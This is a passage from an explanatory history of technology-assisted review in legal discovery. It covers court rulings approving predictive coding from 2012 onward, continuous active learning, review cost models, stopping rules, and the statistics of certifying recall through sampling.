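The plaintiffs' two legal arguments were weaker. They first argued that MSL's lawyers could not certify the production as "complete and correct" under Rule 26(g). Peck replied that those words apply to the information each side must volunteer at the start of a case, whereas a response to a discovery request has to be reasonable. He added that with three million emails, no lawyer using any method could honestly promise completeness. The plaintiffs also argued that Peck should have applied the rules that keep unreliable expert testimony from a jury. Peck answered that those rules govern evidence at trial, where a judge decides whether to admit an email by looking at the email itself, regardless of how it was found.

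Peck called the concerns about reliability premature because the right standard depended on facts that nobody had yet, such as how many documents MSL would produce, at what cost, and what was in the discard pile. One "smoking gun" there might require more training, while several documents that added nothing new might not matter. This is a sensible reason not to rely on recall alone. But waiting meant that the two sides would argue about the standard after seeing the results, when each would know which standard suited it. In *Technology-Assisted Review*, Burns and Morton (2014) admired Peck's opinion but still thought uncertainty about reliability was the plaintiffs' most reasonable objection.

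Peck said that the plaintiffs' own requests provided a standard of relevance. He cited Grossman and Cormack's finding that only about 5% of disagreements between reviewers involve close questions. That figure is open to the same doubts as their similar estimate from the TREC data. MSL's promise to show the plaintiffs its decisions was a better answer.

Peck gave five reasons for approving the method: the parties' agreement to use it, the number of emails, its superiority to manual review and keyword search, the need to control costs, and MSL's openness. The plaintiffs denied that they had agreed, although their own consultant had told Peck that it was a big proponent of the technology. Peck based his claim of superiority on studies by Roitblat and colleagues and by Grossman and Cormack. He wrote that the statistics "clearly show" that software is at least as accurate as manual review. This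 was too confident, because the studies' results depended heavily on the team and on the scoring standard.

Andrew Carter, the district judge, upheld the ruling in April 2012. He could overturn it only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that he considered it speculative to call the method unreliable before anyone had tried it. It also reports that he promised the plaintiffs could return to court if the method failed. A federal appeals court denied a further petition in April 2013, according to a timeline by ComplexDiscovery.

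### A recall target in advance

In a Virginia case from the same spring, a party set a minimum acceptable score before starting its review. Three aircraft hangars at the Dulles Jet Center had collapsed in a snowstorm in 2010, and the owners' computers held an estimated two million or more documents. When their opponents objected to predictive coding, the owners asked the court to approve it. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* compared three ways of finding potentially relevant documents.

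| Method | Time | Cost | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | More than 20,000 hours | More than $2 million | About 60% |
| Keyword search | No estimate | Usually much less than manual review | About 20% |
| Predictive coding | Less than two weeks | About 1% of manual review | 75% or more |

The estimate for manual review implies 100 documents an hour, the highest speed RAND considered for reading documents one by one, so the estimate was low if anything. The recall figures are less dependable. They came from Grossman and Cormack's article, and the figure for predictive coding was the average for Waterloo and H5 at TREC, not for a commercial tool trained on 3,000 documents or fewer.

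Landow also offered to test the result. It would sample the documents the software selected and those it rejected, calculate recall, and continue training the software if recall was below 75%. Its opponents could inspect the samples, apart from privileged documents and sensitive irrelevant ones. Landow pointed out that nobody had ever asked a producing party to sample the documents its first-pass reviewers rejected. It also asked that its opponents pay the extra cost if the judge insisted on a more expensive method.

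K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding* reports that the judge allowed predictive coding in a one-paragraph order that left the opponents free to object once they had the documents. Verga's *Reported Results in Global Aerospace* describes this as the first approval over a requesting party's objection and the first case with results on the record. Lawyers marked 5,000 of what turned out to be 1.3 million documents. *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?*, a post on the vendor blog eDiscovery Daily, reports that the software missed about 31,000 relevant documents, compared with 62,000 for the alternative. The 62,000 must be an estimate, since nobody carried out the alternative.

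### From novelty to routine

By March 2015 Peck could list nine approvals by other judges. In *Rio Tinto* he wrote that it was now "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to. In one of the nine cases, *Dynamo Holdings* (2014), the Internal Revenue Service had called predictive coding an unproven technology. The Tax Court disagreed. It added that courts do not normally tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its documents, so they had little reason to choose between people and software. The agency could return to court if it could later support a claim that the response was incomplete.

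Judges did not always let a party switch to predictive coding after agreeing to another method. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), an insurer had agreed to search by keyword and have people read the results, then wanted to use predictive coding on those results instead. The judge refused, even though she considered the software far more accurate. Another judge allowed Bridgestone a similar switch in its case against IBM that same month.

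Courts disagreed about whether the requesting party could see the seed documents. Some judges required disclosure, while one found no authority to order it. In *Bridgestone*, some seed documents marked non-responsive turned out to be responsive, which shows why a requesting party might want to see them. Peck did not have to decide the question in *Rio Tinto* because both companies had agreed to disclose their seed documents. He suggested that a requesting party could also check a review by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, and sampling the documents marked non-responsive.

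Peck also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review, since a party might then spend more arguing about the software than it saved by using it. But the early users MSL, Landow, Rio Tinto and Vale had already accepted a higher standard by agreeing to sampling and disclosure that opponents had rarely demanded of human reviewers.

The parties in *Rio Tinto* continued to argue over TAR after agreeing on a protocol. Later in 2015, Peck appointed Grossman as special master, an outside expert who helps the court, to deal with these disputes, despite Rio Tinto's objection (*Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, S.D.N.Y. 2015). Few lawyers knew the subject well, and Grossman was one of the researchers whose work had persuaded Peck to approve the method.

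The first approval in Europe came in Ireland. A state-owned bank was suing the businessman Sean Quinn and members of his family, alleging that they had conspired to put €455 million of assets beyond its reach. The case involved more than 680,000 documents, according to the Irish Times' *High Court approves tool to search Quinn family documents*. The defendants wanted people to read every document that matched the keywords, and argued that anything less would breach the bank's duty to disclose. Fullam (2015), in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Ltd and Others v Quinn and Others*, rejected this and allowed predictive coding. Robinson (2017), writing for a vendor in *The Luck of the Irish…and Predictive Coding*, says the court held that in large collections the method is at least as accurate as manual review and probably more so. The Irish Court of Appeal later endorsed TAR too, according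 to A&L Goodbody's *Technology Assisted Review in e-Discovery Endorsed by the Irish Court of Appeal*.

In February 2016, an English court also approved predictive coding, in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016). Companies had sued directors over payments allegedly resulting from a breach of duty, and the parties had 17.6 million documents, or 3.1 million without duplicates, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*. They had agreed to use predictive coding if the court approved. The judgment cited *Da Silva Moore* and the "enormous" expense of a manual search.

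According to A&L Goodbody's *English and Irish Courts clear the way to use technology*, Matthews also reasoned that software can apply one senior lawyer's approach to the whole collection, whereas many junior lawyers would each apply the criteria in their own way. This consistency is an advantage, but it also means the software will repeat the senior lawyer's mistakes throughout the collection. Later that year an English court approved the method over an opponent's objection for the first time, according to Legal IT Insider's *BLP wins first contested predictive coding application* (2016). In December the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, approved TAR in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam*.

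### The producing party chooses

In all these cases, the party searching its files wanted to use the software. In others, the requesting party wanted it. In *Kleen Products* (2012), an antitrust case in Chicago, the plaintiffs asked the court to make the defendants replace their keyword searches with predictive coding. *More on the Ethics of E-Discovery* (Barkett, 2012) describes how the judge moved the discussion from that demand to the defendants' right to choose their own method. In a case about hip implants, a judge likewise refused to make the manufacturer Biomet redo its search. But the producing parties in both cases had already spent more than $1 million, so it was unclear what a court would do if the question came up earlier.

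The question of whether a court should order a party to use TAR came up earlier in Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*. Pauline Hyles, a Black woman who worked for the city's finance department, alleged that it had demoted her, cut her pay and replaced her with a white man. Her lawyers wanted the city to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords and had spent little, if anything, on searching. Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword search, and wrote that he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order the city to do so.

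Peck relied mainly on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, under which the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. The principle is professional guidance rather than a court rule, but Peck treated it as decisive. He explained that the law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, not necessarily the best one available. He allowed that TAR might one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but wrote, "We are not there yet."

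The argument for the principle is that the producing party knows its own files, pays for the search, and is responsible for the result. But the requesting party must show that a search was inadequate, and it sees only what it receives. Peck told Hyles that the city might have to search again if she could demonstrate deficiencies, but he did not order the city to sample what its keywords had missed. The principle had let MSL use predictive coding, and it also let New York use keyword search, which Peck considered a worse method, with less checking.

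### How far cost forced the change

Cost forced the largest litigants to stop reading every document. MSL ruled out reviewing three million emails at $5 each, and Peck wrote that manual review on that scale was too expensive.

But a party could also read less by using keywords or searching fewer people's files. In the first phase of *Da Silva Moore*, Peck excluded the files of the chief executive, who was in France, and of seven male colleagues of the plaintiffs. How much to read was also partly a choice. The vendor's patent implied a review of hundreds of thousands of documents, but MSL chose 40,000 based on what it was willing to spend.

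In some cases, cost was a reason to keep the older methods. New York's reviewers were salaried city lawyers, so saving their time would not have reduced what the city paid, and some vendors charged more for TAR than for keyword search. The defendants in *Kleen Products* would have had to pay for a second search after spending more than $1 million on the first. In a 2012 Delaware case, the judge told both sides to use predictive coding or explain why they should not, though neither had asked for it. The plaintiff had too few documents for the software to save much money, and the judge let it review them without predictive coding.

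Judges promoted predictive coding mostly by encouraging lawyers to use it and removing the risk of going first. Peck wrote in 2012 that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig", which had been one of their main reasons for holding back. English lawyers lacked that reassurance until 2016. Fenwick Elliott's *The use of technology in disclosure* notes that English rules covered how extensive an electronic search should be but not which method to use, so litigants tended to stay with manual review despite its high cost.

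New York's other reason for refusing was that it doubted the two sides could agree on seed documents, since they had argued so much about the scope of the search. Peck thought newer software had already removed this problem. With continuous active learning, reviewers' decisions keep retraining the ranking throughout the review, so the choice of seed documents matters much less.

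## 2014 to 2026: learning while reviewing, and deciding when to stop

Under simple learning, the documents lawyers review most carefully are the training documents, many of which have no value as evidence. In a collection with a richness of 1%, a random batch of 1,000 documents contains about ten responsive ones. Continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, has no separate training stage. Reviewers read the highest-ranked documents from the start, so the software selects what they read throughout the review, and the lawyers have to decide when they have read enough.

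### Rank, read, retrain

Cormack and Grossman described a nearly automatic version of the method in 2015. It works like this:

1. Find one responsive document with a quick search, or write an artificial one from the wording of the request.
2. Add 100 random documents and temporarily label them non-responsive.
3. Train a classifier on these examples, score every document in the collection, and remove the 100 random documents from the training set.
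4. Have a reviewer judge the unread documents with the highest scores, starting with a batch of one.
5. Add the reviewer's decisions to the training set, make the next batch about a tenth larger (at least one document), and return to step 2.

The random documents give the classifier examples to contrast with the responsive ones. When responsive documents are rare, the temporary label is nearly always right. An occasional mistake does little harm because the software draws new random documents in every round. Small early batches let each decision affect the ranking quickly. Batches grow to about 100 documents by the time reviewers have read about 1,000.

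Cormack and Grossman wanted to leave the operator few choices, because the producing party has limited incentive to search well. But that party's reviewers still decide which documents are responsive, and the software learns to apply their interpretation of the request.

Simple learning chooses training documents either by uncertainty sampling or at random. In uncertainty sampling, reviewers judge the documents whose scores are closest to the boundary between responsive and non-responsive. The classifier learns where the boundary is from these documents, but they are often marginal as evidence. With either method, the lawyers must decide when to stop training and freeze the classifier.

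### Eight reviews replayed

In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman compared these three methods by simulating eight reviews. Four used requests that Waterloo's team had worked on at TREC in 2009, and four came from real legal matters. When a method needed a human decision, the program looked up how a reviewer had coded that document in the earlier review. All three methods used the same learning algorithm and batches of 1,000 documents. Continuous learning and uncertainty sampling started from the results of a keyword search.

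The table shows how many thousands of documents a reviewer had to read, during and after training, to reach 75% recall. For uncertainty sampling and random training, it uses the training-set size that turned out to need the least reading.

| Matter | Collection | Richness | Continuous | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
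| Financial forecasts | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football and gambling | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Legal matter D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Across the eight matters, continuous learning needed about 75,000 documents and random training about 365,000. Uncertainty sampling needed only 83,000 because Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to choose the best point to stop training. A real team could easily choose the wrong point. On the prepay request, stopping after 2,000 training documents instead of the best number raised the total number of documents to read from 7,000 to 237,000.

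The simulation also tested Peck's view that the first examples matter much less under continuous learning. Starting from 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search made little difference in seven of the eight matters. In the eighth, on financial forecasts, the random start contained only two responsive documents, and reaching 75% recall required reviewing 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. The 2015 version avoids this problem by starting from a document known to be responsive.

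Some lawyers had argued for training the software on random documents because they feared that hand-picked examples would bias it. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples have blind spots too. In their example, a collection has 1 million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but might well contain no relevant spreadsheets, so the software could learn to reject spreadsheets in general.

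Continuous learning's advantage over random training is large enough that most doubts about the experiment don't overturn it, but its narrow lead over uncertainty sampling is less certain. The simulated reviewer always coded a document the same way, which real reviewers don't do. For the TREC requests, its decisions came from Waterloo's submissions. A forerunner of continuous learning had helped produce those submissions, which may have favoured the method. None of the collections had a richness above 4%, and Cormack and Grossman expected the advantage over random training to shrink, but not disappear, in richer collections.

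### Training on a sample

Continuous learning requires people to read every responsive document the method finds, however good the ranking is. Reaching 80% recall in a collection with 500,000 responsive documents therefore takes at least 400,000 human decisions. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, proposed a version for cases where that is too many.

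The patent *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach* describes the method. The software draws a large random sample from the collection and ranks it. As before, it takes growing batches from the top of the ranking, but once a batch exceeds a set size, the reviewer judges only a random part of it. If a batch has 1,000 documents and the reviewer finds 12 responsive ones among 30, the software estimates that the batch contains 400. It adds up these estimates to estimate the richness of the sample, and therefore of the collection. It then sets a cut-off score to reach a chosen recall and classifies the whole collection.

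Human work grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. If each batch is a tenth larger than the last and the reviewer judges 30 documents from each, a sample ten times as large needs about 24 more batches (1.1^24 ≈ 10), or about 720 more decisions. The sample size need not depend on the collection's size. Cormack and Grossman report that a fixed amount of training worked for collections ranging from thousands to millions of documents.

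Unlike ordinary continuous learning, the method also estimates its own recall and precision. But these estimates depend on the reviewer's decisions during training. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a whole category of documents, those documents are left out of both the number found and the number that should have been found, so estimated recall can stay high. Most of the collection remains unread when training ends, so the producing party must either pay people to check the documents above the cut-off or trust the classifier. Cormack and Grossman later compared language models with the scalable method.

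### What each reader costs

The 2014 comparison treated every document as equally expensive to read. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) dropped that assumption. A senior law-firm associate who trains the software may charge up to $1,000 an hour, while a contract lawyer who reads the remaining documents may cost $40. Responsive documents can also take longer to review, since someone has to read them properly and check them for privilege.

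Their model compares a one-phase review, in which training continues until the end, with a two-phase review, in which a different and usually cheaper team reads down a frozen ranking. Each phase has one price for responsive documents and another for non-responsive ones:

Cost = a₁F + a₀(T − F) + b₁(Q − F) + b₀(L − (Q − F))

T is the number of documents read in training, and F is the number of responsive documents among them. Q is the number of responsive documents needed to reach the recall target, and L is the number of documents that reviewers must still read to find the rest. A responsive document costs a₁ to review during training and b₁ afterwards, while a non-responsive document costs a₀ during training and b₀ afterwards. A one-phase review reaches Q during training, so the last two terms are zero. If responsive and non-responsive documents cost the same within each phase, the formula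 simplifies to aT + bL.

Yang and colleagues apply the model to a category of news stories, with batches of 200 documents and a target of 80% recall. A one-phase review reaches the target after 20 batches. When training costs ten times as much per document as later review, the cheapest plan is to stop training after nine batches, which costs 41% less than the one-phase review. The table shows the costs in dollars. Its figure of 5,600 documents reviewed after training is calculated from the published saving.

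| | Train for 20 batches | Train for 9 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read in training | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Documents read afterwards | Almost none | About 5,600 |
| Cost if every document costs $1 | $4,000 | $7,400 |
| Cost if training costs $10 and later review $1 | $40,000 | $23,600 |

The two-phase review reads almost twice as many documents, because the ranking stops improving after nine batches. If documents cost the same to review in both phases, the extra reading wastes money. If training documents cost ten times as much as later ones, another training batch of 200 is worth its cost only if it removes at least 2,000 documents from the later review, and after nine batches it no longer does. When training cost five times as much as later review and responsive documents cost five times as much as others, the best time to stop was after six batches.

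Yang and colleagues then tested the model on 804,414 news articles, on a fifth of those articles, and on 274,124 emails to and from Jeb Bush when he was governor of Florida. When training and review were priced equally, a one-phase review was about 10% to 20% cheaper than a two-phase review that used uncertainty sampling. When training was ten times as expensive, a two-phase review that trained on the top-ranked documents was 36% to 47% cheaper than a one-phase review. Yang and colleagues called the claim that one-phase reviews are always better "simply incorrect". Both sides had commercial interests. Cormack and Grossman had filed patents on continuous active learning and trademarked its name, and Lewis worked for Reveal, the software vendor.

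These results fit the 2014 findings, since continuous learning did best when every document cost the same to review. They also explain why two-phase reviews survived. Under the US Justice Department's model agreement for antitrust investigations, nobody reviews the classifier's decisions on responsiveness after training, so a document in the second phase costs very little. But the estimated savings are upper limits, because the calculation assumes lawyers stop each phase at exactly the right moment.

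### Why 80% in the sample means less than 80%

One common way to decide when to stop is to have an expert reviewer judge a random sample of documents before the main review. Suppose the expert finds ten responsive documents. The lawyers withhold these judgments from the software and count how many of the ten the main review reaches. When it has reached eight, they estimate recall at 80% and stop.

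On average, recall at that moment is below 80%. The ten known documents fall at random places in the order in which the review would find all the responsive documents. They divide that order into 11 gaps, which are equal on average. The eighth known document comes at the end of the eighth gap, so average recall at that point is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. By the binomial formula, about 68% of such reviews would stop before reaching 80%. A larger sample shrinks the shortfall, but with 100 known documents about 56% of reviews would still stop too early.

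*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) traces the problem to repeated checking. A single estimate made at a time fixed in advance is about as likely to be too high as too low. But lawyers who check after every batch stop the first time the estimate reaches 80%, which is more likely when the estimate is too high. If the estimate is too low, they continue reviewing and check again later.

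The same bias arises when a team samples the discard pile, resumes the review if the sample contains too many responsive documents, and later draws a new sample. If an inadequate review had a 10% chance of passing any one check by luck, and its quality did not improve between checks, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. In practice, more review improves recall, but the team still gets several chances to pass by luck.

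### A rule that allows for luck

Lewis and colleagues corrected the bias by requiring the review to find more of the known documents. Before the review starts, the lawyers calculate how many it must reach, and they stop only when it has reached that many. If r is the number of known responsive documents, t the recall target and 1 − α the confidence level, the required number is the smallest j for which

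Σ C(r, k) tᵏ(1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 1 − α, summing from k = 0 to k = j − 1

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of r. The sum is the probability that a review with recall t would have found fewer than j of the known documents. For a target of 80% at 95% confidence, j must be high enough that a review with 80% recall would find j or more of the known documents at most 5% of the time.

With 14 known documents, the review must find all 14 before it can stop. Each has an 80% chance of turning up by the time recall reaches 80%, so the chance that all 14 have turned up by then is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 documents the chance would be 5.5%, so 13 are too few to give 95% confidence even if the review finds every one. With 158 known documents, the review can stop after finding 135, or 85%. The lawyers can check the count as often as they like, because they fixed the required number in advance.

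Finding the known documents takes a lot of reading. At a richness of 1%, an expert reviewer must judge about 1,400 random documents to find 14 responsive ones and about 15,800 to find 158. The larger sample requires about 14,400 more decisions before the main review begins.

It can still reduce the total number of documents reviewers have to read. A review that must find all 14 known documents can stop only when it reaches the last of them, which is often near the end of the ranking. Average recall is then 14 ÷ 15, or 93%, and in about half of reviews it exceeds 95%. With 158 known documents, a review can stop after finding 135 of them, when average recall is 135 ÷ 159, or 85%. Responsive documents become rarer further down the ranking, so raising recall from 85% to 95% may require reading tens of thousands more documents.

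Lewis and colleagues tested this on about 160,000 news articles, drawing 100 different samples of each size. In one category, where 3% of the articles were relevant, the unluckiest sample of 14 relevant documents resulted in 152,324 document readings, almost as many as there were documents in the collection. A sample size of 129 required the least reading in the worst case. But in an easy category about Algeria, the smallest sample required the least reading. The ranking found every relevant article within 6,400 documents, so overshooting the target added little work, while each relevant document in the sample required reading about 410 irrelevant ones. Small differences in sample size also matter. A review with 22 known relevant documents can miss one and usually requires less reading than a review with 21, which must find them all.

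A producing party has another reason to avoid producing more than it must. Lewis and colleagues observe that a litigant who would rather hand over nothing, but must produce 80% of the responsive documents, gains nothing by giving its opponent 90%. The requesting party, which does not pay for the review, would prefer 90%.

The guarantee assumes that the expert judged the sample correctly, although reviewers often disagree. If the expert wrongly marks one of 14 documents as responsive, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the review could continue through almost the whole collection. With 158 known documents, one such error matters little. But a systematic error, such as reading the request too narrowly, affects a sample of any size. Lewis and colleagues left disagreement between reviewers to future work.

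### Stopping without a sample

Many teams do not want to pay for a random sample, so they rely on rules of thumb that use only the documents reviewers have already read. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested several of these:

- The 2,399 rule stops the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every responsive document found. The number is the sample size familiar from *Da Silva Moore*.
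- The batch rule stops it when a batch of 200 contains 20 or fewer responsive documents, meaning that reviewers must read at least ten documents to find one.
- The knee rule looks for the bend in the curve of responsive documents found. Once reviewers have found at least 150, it stops the review when the rate of finding them before the bend was at least six times the rate after it.
- The budget rule adds to a similar test a minimum amount of reading, based on how many random documents it would take to find ten responsive ones.
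- The model-based rule, which Yang and colleagues proposed, adds up the classifier's probabilities for the unread documents to estimate how many responsive ones remain. It stops the review when the lower end of a confidence interval for recall reaches the target.

They ran each rule 450 times, using ten different starting documents for each of 45 categories of news articles. The table gives the typical error in recall (the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points) and the average cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost. Overshooting the recall target counts as an error, and the cost includes the reading needed to make up any shortfall.

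| Rule | Error, 70% target | Cost, 70% target | Error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 26 | 3.8 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Batch | 50 | 13.7 | 63 | 10.3 |
| Knee | 18 | 2.4 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Budget | 18 | 4.0 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Model-based | 21 | 2.4 | 15 | 3.4 |

The batch rule is appealing because it resembles proportionality, in that lawyers stop when finding another document costs too much, but it often ended reviews far too early. One poor batch is weak evidence that the next will also be poor. Waiting for further poor batches reduced the error at the 70% target from 50 points to 35. The knee and model-based rules did much better, but they still typically missed by 15 to 20 points, which is too inaccurate to establish that a particular review reached 80%.

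In one case that Yang and colleagues examined closely, rules based on a random sample were much more accurate than the rules of thumb. Their total cost was usually higher, but at a 90% recall target it was similar or lower. So an investigator looking for a few key emails might reasonably use the knee rule, while a party that has promised a court a particular recall needs a sample.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

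The goal of all these rules is to find a large enough share of the responsive documents. In 2026, Aaron Fletcher and Mark Stevenson proposed rules for people who read documents to make a decision and can stop once more reading is unlikely to change it.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, compare the value of the next document with the cost of reading it. The reader continues only if

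p × V > c

where p is the chance that the next document provides useful evidence, V is the value of knowing the right answer for certain, and c is the cost of reading one document. Suppose that a company is deciding whether to file a patent application and that a wrong decision would leave it $100,000 worse off than the right one. It thinks there is a 10% chance that an earlier publication already describes the invention. If it files now, it has a 10% chance of being wrong, so certainty is worth $10,000. If a document costs $2 to read, the company should continue as long as the next one has more than a 0.02% chance of revealing such a publication.

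Fletcher and Stevenson tested this on 1,000 simulated patent decisions. With equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, one version of their rule stopped after 3.3 documents on average and led to the right decision 92% of the time. The quantile rule from 2021 needed 2,148 documents and was always right, but it scored far worse once they subtracted a penalty for reading. The size of that penalty largely determined the result. Reading 500 documents lowered the score by as much as making a wrong decision instead of a right one, so a rule that needed thousands could not score better.

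The results were less one-sided on medical reviews, where evidence builds up over many studies. With equal penalties again, the best version of the new rule stopped after 621 documents and reached the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 453 documents and 74% for the quantile rule. But Fletcher and Stevenson had tuned the quantile rule to maximise their own score, and its average recall was only 25%, so the comparison did not test the rule's usual guarantee. When the reader was willing to act on weak evidence, simply reading 100 documents scored best.

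*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses a simpler stopping rule that needs no prices. For example, a reviewer may want to know whether a diagnostic test detects at least 75% of cases of a disease. After each relevant study, the reviewer recalculates the estimated share of cases detected and its 95% confidence interval, and stops when the whole interval lies above or below 75%.

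Across 135 medical questions, this rule reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 93% of the time, while leaving 74% of the documents unread and finding only 42% of the relevant studies. A version of the knee rule agreed with the full evidence more often, 98% of the time, and left 75% of the documents unread. The confidence-based rule was better at continuing when the evidence was too weak to settle the question. It also has the weakness that Lewis and colleagues identified in the older rules, because a reader who recalculates the interval after every study has many chances to stop on a chance result.

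Neither approach transfers easily to discovery. A company deciding whether to file a patent both pays for the reading and benefits from the answer. In a lawsuit, the producing party pays but the requesting party benefits, so the producing party could hardly stop just because it had read enough to make up its own mind about the case. Proportionality requires weighing the value of more searching against its cost, but the producing party does not know exactly what its opponent hopes to prove, and it has reason to put a low value on the documents it has not yet found.

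A recall target avoids that problem because the two sides can agree on it without agreeing on what any document is worth. But the requesting party still has to trust the expert decisions behind the sample, and it often cannot see them. This led to disputes over how to check a finished review.

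## 2015 to 2026: disputes over sampling and proof of recall

Judges who approved TAR usually left open how a party should prove that it had worked. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck wanted to see the results before he chose a standard. In September 2015 the court in *Rio Tinto* set a validation protocol for both companies. The same review can score twice as high under one protocol as under another, and over the next decade lawyers often fought over which documents a protocol should sample, who should judge them, and how much of the result the requesting party should see.

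### What 2,400 documents can show

Many protocols call for a sample of about 2,400 documents, which is enough to estimate richness to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) rejects as simply false the common assumption among lawyers that a sample of this size estimates recall just as precisely.

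At a richness of 1%, a random sample of 2,400 documents contains about 24 responsive ones. If the review found 18 of them, estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 90%, so the lawyers cannot tell whether the review missed a tenth of the responsive documents or almost half. The two-point margin is not much use for richness either, since around 1% it runs from below zero to 3%. By the same formula, measuring recall to within two points takes about 2,400 responsive documents, and an expert would have to judge about 240,000 documents to find them.

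Ahmadia and colleagues work through a similar case with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. The review marks 8,500 documents as responsive. The lawyers then sample 1,500 of the other 491,500 and find ten responsive ones, which suggests the review missed about 3,300. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as known when it is an estimate from an earlier sample.

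Recall is much easier to check when a large share of the collection is responsive. In another of their examples, a quarter of the documents are responsive, and a sample of 1,600 gives a recall estimate of 87.5%, plus or minus 3.3 points.

Even when a sample contains no responsive documents, the discard pile may contain many. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb, the share of responsive documents in the pile could be as high as three divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. If an expert judges 2,000 documents from a discard pile of 4 million and finds none responsive, the pile could still hold as many as 6,000 responsive documents.

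### The discard pile or the whole collection

A continuous active learning review leaves three groups of documents: those the reviewers accepted as responsive, those they rejected, and the discard pile. Producing parties have often sampled only the discard pile. They multiply its size by the elusion rate, the share of sampled documents that are responsive, to estimate how many responsive documents it holds. They then estimate recall by dividing the number of accepted documents by the sum of that number and the estimated number of responsive documents in the discard pile.

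This calculation assumes the reviewers made no mistakes. Any responsive document they rejected drops out of the calculation, and any unresponsive one they accepted counts as a success.

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company, shows how much this can matter. He imagines a collection of 5 million documents and an expert who judges a sample from each group.

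| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Discard pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the discard pile alone, estimated recall looks respectable:

250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

With all three groups, it is less than half as high:

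225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

Forrest chose an extreme case, in which the reviewers rejected more responsive documents than they accepted. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 10% of the documents reviewers reject are responsive, not 40% as in this example. At 10%, recall would be 59%, still about 17 points below the figure from the discard pile.

O'Halloran and colleagues measured the gap on a real review in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024). Grossman and Cormack were among the five authors. They used 169,000 documents from a collection of more than 300 million and estimated recall both ways. ACEDS gives five of their comparisons:

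| Recall from all groups | Recall from the discard pile alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 94% | 29 |
| 69% | 89% | 20 |
| 24% | 40% | 16 |
| 42% | 67% | 25 |
| 55% | 91% | 36 |

Forrest picked these as examples of overestimation, so the average gap of 25 points may not be typical. But they show that lawyers cannot correct the elusion-based score by subtracting a standard amount, because the review with 55% recall scored higher on that measure than the one with 69%. In Redgrave's 2026 test, one review scored 100% on a sample of the discard pile and 64% on a sample of everything.

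A party can sample the whole collection in two ways. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample for most cases. Grossman and Cormack prefer a stratified sample, which takes a fixed number of documents from each group. In Forrest's example, a single random sample of 3,000 documents would include only about 150 that the reviewers accepted, and its margin of error for recall would be about five percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the stratified sample of the same size. Either sample would have exposed the reviewers' mistakes.

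### Who judges the sample

An expert who judges only the discard pile knows that the software has rejected every document in it, and people who know an earlier decision tend to be influenced by it, even unintentionally. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend blind judging, in which the producing party shuffles documents from all the groups together and the expert does not see which group a document came from, how anyone marked it before, or what score the software gave it.

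Grossman and Cormack illustrate the danger with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators found that Hans could answer only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues. An expert reviewer who can guess how colleagues marked a document is in a similar position.

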